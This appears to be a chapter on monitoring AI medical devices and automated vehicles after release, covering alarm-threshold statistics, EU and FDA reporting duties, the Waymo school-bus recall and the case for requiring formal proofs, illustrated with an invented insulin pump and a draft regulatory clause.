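A hypothetical program checks 10,000 scans a month for a disease. In a typical month, 200 of the patients have it. The program flags 500 scans, including 184 of those 200, so it misses 16 cases, or 8%.

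Doctors follow up the flagged scans, but the hospital learns of a missed case only if the patient returns with symptoms. If half of the patients with missed cases return, the hospital knows of 192 cases, including 8 misses, and the miss rate appears to be 4.2%. The maker therefore needs a source of diagnoses that doesn't depend on the program. Having doctors review a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged scans would find fewer than one missed case a month on average. It is more efficient to review a larger share of the scans that scored just below the program's threshold, as long as the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling.

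Missing outcomes are rarely a random sample. A wearer who stops using a pump after a bad night sends no more data, so data from the remaining wearers make the pump look safer than it is.

Treatment can also change the outcome the maker wants to measure. Suppose that, without help, 100 patients on the intensive-care monitor from the previous section would become unstable. The monitor raises an alarm for 90 of them, and the staff's response prevents 60 of those emergencies. The records then show 40 emergencies, 30 of them with an alarm, so the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 75% when it is really 90%. The 60 prevented emergencies look like false alarms, and retraining on these records would lead the model to classify such patients as safe.

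To avoid this, the maker can record what the staff did after each alarm and have doctors judge whether the treatment was necessary. During a staged release, it can also compare wards that have the monitor with wards still waiting for it.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Suppose that an independent review confirms 200 cases of the disease every month, including the missed ones. At the normal miss rate of 8%, the expected number of misses is 16, with a standard deviation of

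√(200 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 3.8.

An alarm threshold of 24 misses is about two standard deviations above normal. An exact calculation gives a 3% chance of a false alarm in any month, or about one every 33 months.

If the miss rate rises to 12%, the expected count is 24. Each month then has roughly an even chance of an alarm, so detection takes about two months on average. There is about a one in 20 chance that four months pass without an alarm. The program misses eight extra cases each month. If doctors need three months to confirm a case, the average delay grows to about five months and the extra misses to about 40.

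Raising the threshold to 28 would reduce false alarms to about one in 30 years, but detecting the same deterioration would take four and a half months on average. Adding up the counts from several months helps detect smaller changes. Monthly counts of 21, 22, 23 and 22 are all below a threshold of 24, but their total of 88 is more than three standard deviations above the expected 64.

An overall count can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 20 of the 200 cases are children, and the miss rate triples to 24% for them alone, the expected number of misses rises only from 16 to 19. The chance of an alarm is then about 15% a month, so the maker should also track children separately, over a longer period because there are few of them.

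### Who acts, and when to stop

The table shows part of a plan for the invented pump. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Measurement | Source and delay | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose reading | Pump logs, one day | Shift of 5 mg/dl since the acceptance test | Data team checks the sensors within two days |
| Share of proposed doses that the limiter reduces | Pump logs, one day | Twice the share in the acceptance test | Engineers investigate the network within a day |
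| Time with glucose below 70 mg/dl | Sensor, one week | More than 4% in any age group | Medical lead decides within a day whether to restrict use |
| Silenced alarms | Pump logs, one week | Twice the usual share | Usability team interviews wearers |
| Insulin delivered above the 6.0-unit cap | Pump motor records, one day | A single case | Safety officer stops automatic dosing by the network within hours |

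The program that checks scans will always miss some cases, so its maker needs statistics to tell whether something has changed. The proof for the pump's limiter rules out any delivery above the cap, so even one means that an assumption behind the proof is false (perhaps the driver repeated a command), and every pump may have the same fault.

Stopping the pump completely would leave wearers without insulin, so the safety officer needs less drastic options, such as switching to the fallback controller, returning to the previous version or withdrawing the pump from one group of patients. The plan should let the officer use these options before anyone has found the cause of a problem. A corrected version must then go through the change approval process.

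### Duties under EU law

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a monitoring plan. The original text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a legally binding template for the plan by February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation.

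Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, these include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the system caused it indirectly, and the compliance firm Standard Intelligence gives the example of a wrong analysis that leads a doctor to harm a patient. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread violation of rights. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, so it should preserve the faulty version and its logs before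 installing a fix.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, so the pump's maker would report a fatal overdose under medical device law, which has its own deadlines. That law also requires a surveillance plan. IPN's *MDCG 2025-10* summarises EU guidance on these plans from December 2025. The plan should include proactive data collection with defined methods, and manufacturers should use the findings to inform risk management and design.

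Some reports now go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. For example, a company reports to the AI Office if it uses its own general-purpose model to build a system that ranks emergency calls. This change doesn't apply to AI in regulated products such as the pump.

The postponement of the high-risk rules covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the two articles probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

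Guidance on incident reports is also incomplete. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance until November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

### Medical devices in the United States

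American device makers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft, adds recommendations for finding a decline in performance before it hurts anyone. A monitoring plan may describe:

- how the maker will detect changes in performance and assess their effect on safety
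- how it will watch for possible causes, including new patient populations, shifts in the inputs, corrupted data and changes in users' behaviour
- how it will deploy updates and corrections in time
- how it will tell users about the results.

The draft warns that users may not notice a decline if the device is highly automated, or if it makes predictions that a different doctor follows up later.

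The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a device that enters the market as substantially equivalent to an earlier one, as most AI devices do, unless the rules for that type of device call for it. The FDA may require monitoring for a new type of device, and may make it a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. A maker can also offer a plan voluntarily to control risk. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, which suggests that it didn't consider the methods settled.

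### What recalls and incident reports reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. The 6% figure doesn't measure how many devices have lost accuracy, because some recalls had nothing to do with the learned component, and a maker that never checks its device's accuracy has no reason to recall it.

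Incident reports often don't identify the algorithm's role. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and that 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the same FDA database in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* and concluded that it is inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices.

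The problem arises partly because the database relies on someone noticing an individual event. A nurse can report that a pump leaked, but nobody at one hospital can see that a program's miss rate has risen from 8% to 12%, because each miss looks like earlier ones. The maker can improve each report by automatically attaching the software version, the inputs and the model's output.

### A vehicle recall from first signal to fix

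In the United States, companies that operate automated vehicles must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026) describes a crash on 23 January 2026, in which a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in California and caused minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

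The reporting order covers crashes, so it can miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains most of this chronology.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo creates a software release that changes how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users; most cars receive it in mid-September |
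| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then continues while the bus's stop arm is still out |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages on all 3,067 vehicles |
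| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a formal recall |

The cause was an interaction between a new prediction method and an existing feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had worked before, but with the new method the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. A regression test of the requirement "Once stopped for a school bus, stay stopped until the stop arm retracts" might have caught this before release, if it had included the right situations.

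After the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus, Waymo took 38 days to decide to release a fix and another 18 to finish installing it. Its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 16 million miles over that period. No collisions resulted, so a monitoring plan that counted only injuries would have missed the defect. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

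NHTSA learned through a media report from Atlanta that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus. The document that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists that one report and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA inferred from the fleet's mileage that other cases were likely.

The Austin, Texas, school district documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo had written on 5 November about its software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since installation took until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem, but Waymo declined. Waymo was more cautious in two recalls in 2026. NHTSA (2026) records that it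 tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a fix for cars that drove into standing water. According to NHTSA, it also restricted motorway driving after cars entered closed construction zones.

The school bus violations continued after the software fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix. The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Waymo therefore has to monitor its remote staff's answers as well as its software.

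On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March. Citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on someone recording the violation. The bus in the January case had cameras that photograph passing cars, but a district without them could have just as many violations and report almost none.

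## Deciding when to make formal evidence mandatory

No current AI rule requires a proof, so developers can choose whether to offer one. A regulator, a standards committee or a large customer could make proofs mandatory. Whoever drafts such a requirement has to decide which products it covers, what developers must prove and which changes require a new proof. Some experience is available from security products and railways, but nearly all of it is with conventional code.

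### Regimes that already ask for formal work

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards, define seven assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer must write a formal model of the product's security rules and prove that the modelled product cannot reach an insecure state. EAL7 also requires formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design, but it does not require any proof about the code itself.

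Earlier editions let the developer list which rules to model. Under the 2022 edition, the model must normally cover all of the product's security functions, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *SPM interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024). This makes it harder for developers to model only the easy parts, although they usually still write the document that defines those functions. Public figures on the cost and findings of the formal work are scarce, so the scheme offers an example of how to word a rule but little evidence that the rule is worthwhile.

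The European railway software standard, EN 50716, grades software by safety integrity level (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest. The standard, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), recommends formal proof of software components at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommends" it at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative. But the standard lists combinations of techniques that the assessor must accept. At SIL 3 and 4, the accepted combinations are testing and a measure of test coverage, with either formal proof or static analysis, which examines code without running it. A developer can therefore reach SIL 4 without formal proof, but has to test in either case.

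EN 50716 advises against machine learning at SIL 1 to 4, so a developer who uses it at those levels has to explain why. A draft amendment, described in EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify this advice without changing the technical requirements.

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has gone further than the standard. In the 1980s, track trials of SACEM, a train protection system with about 60,000 lines of code, revealed unsafe behaviour that the supplier's validation had missed. Experts then modelled the finished code by hand and tried to prove it safe. Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, report that this work exposed more than ten unsafe scenarios before the system entered service in 1989. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years that followed.

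For the driverless line 14, RATP made its supplier use the B method, in which engineers turn a formal specification into code in small steps and prove each step correct. The line opened in 1998, and by 2016 its software had never needed to be modified. But when RATP began renewing other lines, only two suppliers used B, and European procurement law required open competition. RATP's tenders then asked for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity". Bonvoisin presents this wording as the solution, but Blanc and Ordioni say RATP had to remove it.

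Since 2010, RATP's assessors have done the proofs themselves, translating suppliers' finished software into a formal model and checking safety properties on that, whatever method the supplier used. Bonvoisin writes that every use of this approach, called PERF, has revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. The first use on a project costs about as much as conventional assessment, but later changes are much cheaper to check. Replacing validation tests with proof cut the overall validation workload by roughly 25%. These figures come from RATP's own engineers, who had long championed formal methods. Blanc and Ordioni concede that a proof can take a long time or end without an answer, and that the translation tools are hard to use on handwritten code.

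### Proposals to go further

Passmore and Ignatovich (2017), whose company sells verification tools to the financial industry, proposed that trading venues file formal models of their rules with regulators. Venues usually describe in prose how they rank and match orders, and prose can hide contradictions. Suppose a venue puts the larger of two orders first if their sizes differ by at least 100 shares, and otherwise the earlier one. Three orders arrive:

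- C, for 180 shares, at 10:00
- B, for 240 shares, at 10:01
- A, for 300 shares, at 10:02.

C goes ahead of B, and B goes ahead of A, because each arrived earlier and the sizes are close. But A goes ahead of C because A is 120 shares larger, so no consistent queue exists. A solver can find such a cycle in a formal model automatically. A regulator could ask for such a model without requiring any proof, and then run its own queries on it.

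*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader proposal. Developers would have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee for AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability. The guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. It can be an absolute proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The invented insulin pump already has a small version of this. Its world model is the equation for insulin on board, its specification is the 6.0-unit cap, and its certificate is the inductive proof.

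The British research agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to demonstrate the idea, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check each output against a specification. The programme has since changed course. Its then director explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that funding specialised ones no longer made sense. The current director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

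ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives the programme's total funding as £59 million. ARIA has cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. Ammann still lists medical device controllers as a possible application, but the programme ends in late 2027, so it may not produce an example that drafters of medical rules could copy.

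### Objections to a mandate

A proof about a machine in the open world requires a model of that world, which often doesn't exist. For example, a chatbot could harm a patient by persuading them to skip a dose, and proving that it won't would require a model of how people respond to what it says. A reader responding to Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) raised this problem, asking how anyone would model human psychology. Another critic, who had attended the workshop where the original proposal was drafted, complained that advocates cite simple, closed systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that they are necessary.

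Ammann replies that a model has to be accurate but not exact. A proof can rest on a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, as long as that is true. The pump's model works this way, because it assumes that wearers clear 8% of their active insulin in each five-minute step, when most clear more. But caution makes a product less useful. Halving the assumed rate to 4% would also halve the largest dose the limiter can sustain. A model in which wearers clear no insulin would be safe for everyone, but the pump would have to stop permanently after delivering 6.0 units. A mandate therefore makes sense only where a cautious model still allows a useful product. That is true of a dose limiter, but nobody has shown it for pedestrian detection or free conversation.

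Runtime monitoring seems useful for the pump, despite the same critic's claim that it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. The guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can check some of them.

A mandate could also make products less safe if it drew effort towards whatever is easiest to prove. Suppose a pump maker has ten engineer-months for safety work and the law requires a proof that takes six. Only four remain for blocked tubes and confusing alarms, which may be bigger dangers. The certificate may also reassure managers and doctors about hazards it doesn't cover. A drafter can reduce these risks by choosing the property to be proved from the hazard analysis, and by requiring the maker to list the hazards the proof leaves out and give other evidence for each. EN 50716 also helps by keeping tests mandatory. These measures don't give the maker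 more engineering time, so the required proof has to address a hazard serious enough to justify the time it takes.

Cost has been the main practical obstacle. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, notes that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, 344 lines per person-year, verifying a large product would be prohibitively expensive, but verifying a 25-line dosing function like the one in GlucOS would take about four person-weeks. The estimate is rough, but it shows why a proportionate rule would cover only the components whose failure can kill.

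Proofs are also getting cheaper. ARIA cites *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025), in which general-purpose language models wrote verified programs for 82% of specifications in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those models are old, and the AI-written proofs described earlier cover far larger programs. But the benchmark supplied the specifications. A pump maker would still have to pay for the hazard analysis, the clinical data behind the 8% and the people who review the formula.

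Even a cheap proof is of little use if the assessor can't judge it. In 2016, Bonvoisin declared the skills shortage over because universities taught formal methods and specialist firms sold expertise. That may be true in Paris, where assessors regularly practise on signalling software, but a notified body that sees a few pumps a year gets less practice. ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, still describe the methods as requiring considerable expertise, and Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) calls them "a specialist's instrument".

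With an independent checker, the assessor only has to judge the property, the assumptions and whether what was checked matches the product on sale. For the limiter, a doctor and a software engineer could probably do this together. If assessors lack the experience even for this, the authority could commission a shared laboratory or delay the requirement until assessors have worked through a few voluntary cases.

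The last worry is that a rule written around today's tools would protect their sellers and keep out better tools. RATP's trouble with the B method shows that this can happen within a few years. A rule can avoid this by stating what developers must establish and letting them choose the tools.

### Requiring a result or a method

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a proof if the developer offers one | DO-333 in aviation | Developers with the weakest designs may never try |
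| Recommend proof and make developers justify alternatives | EN 50716 | The approved alternatives make proof easy to avoid |
| Require a named method | The B method on line 14 | Few suppliers may use it |
| Require a result and set the strength of the evidence | The draft clause below | The assessor has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough |
| Have the authority or buyer do the proof | PERF at RATP | It needs the source code and a permanent team of experts |

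A rule that requires a method is easy to enforce, because the assessor only has to check that the developer used the method correctly. But a developer who must "apply formal methods to the dose limiter" could comply by proving that the code never divides by zero. A rule that requires a result is tied to the danger itself, and it stays relevant when tools improve. For the pump's limiter, the developer could demonstrate the result by induction or, if the software counts in whole hundredths of a unit, by running every possible step.

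However, a rule that specifies only a result is too vague. If it requires only that the pump must not overdose the wearer, a developer could offer a month of failure-free tests as evidence. The rule must therefore also specify how strong the evidence has to be, for example that it covers every input and an unlimited number of steps.

For most products, it seems sufficient to make developers justify any alternative to formal methods, as EN 50716 does. Requiring formal evidence is worth the extra burden where a small piece of conventional code is the last barrier between a learned component and a fatal action, because such code is easy to verify and its surroundings are simple enough to model. For the learned component, an authority could instead set a maximum failure probability and accept statistical evidence.

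### A clause for the insulin pump

The following draft uses the invented pump's numbers.

The pump shall never cause the wearer to have more than 6.0 units of insulin from the pump on board, whatever doses the neural network proposes and however long the pump runs. The maker shall provide formal evidence of this for the dose limiter, including the code that stores and restores its count of insulin on board. The evidence may assume that every intended wearer clears at least 8% of active insulin every five minutes, that the pump delivers no more than the limiter commands, and that the count is never too low after a restart, but the maker shall support each assumption with clinical data or tests. The maker may use any sound method that covers every input and an unlimited number of steps. The evidence shall account for rounding and apply to the released binary, and the assessor shall be able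 to check it with a tool that the maker did not write. The maker shall also list the hazards that this evidence does not cover, including too little insulin and insulin from other sources, and provide other evidence for each. The maker shall renew the affected evidence before it changes the limiter, the compiler, the pump driver or the intended group of wearers. If a pump exceeds the 6.0-unit limit, or if data contradict an assumption, the maker shall inform the assessor within two days and review the evidence. Retraining the neural network does not require the maker to renew or review the evidence.

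Only paragraph 4 concerns method, and a tool not yet invented could satisfy it. A bounded check to depth 8 would not be enough on its own. A pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy paragraph 1, which is why paragraph 5 is included.

The exemption for retraining gives makers a reason to keep the limiter small and separate from the network. A maker that let the network adjust the limiter's settings would lose the exemption, because each retrained network could then change the limiter.

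The clause would need another sentence if doctors could set a lower cap for some wearers. A doctor who lowered the cap from 6.0 to 4.0 units while the wearer had 5.0 on board would put the pump in breach, although the software had made no mistake. That sentence could require the pump to stop dosing until the amount falls below the new cap. With the amount falling 8% per step, this would take three steps, or 15 minutes.
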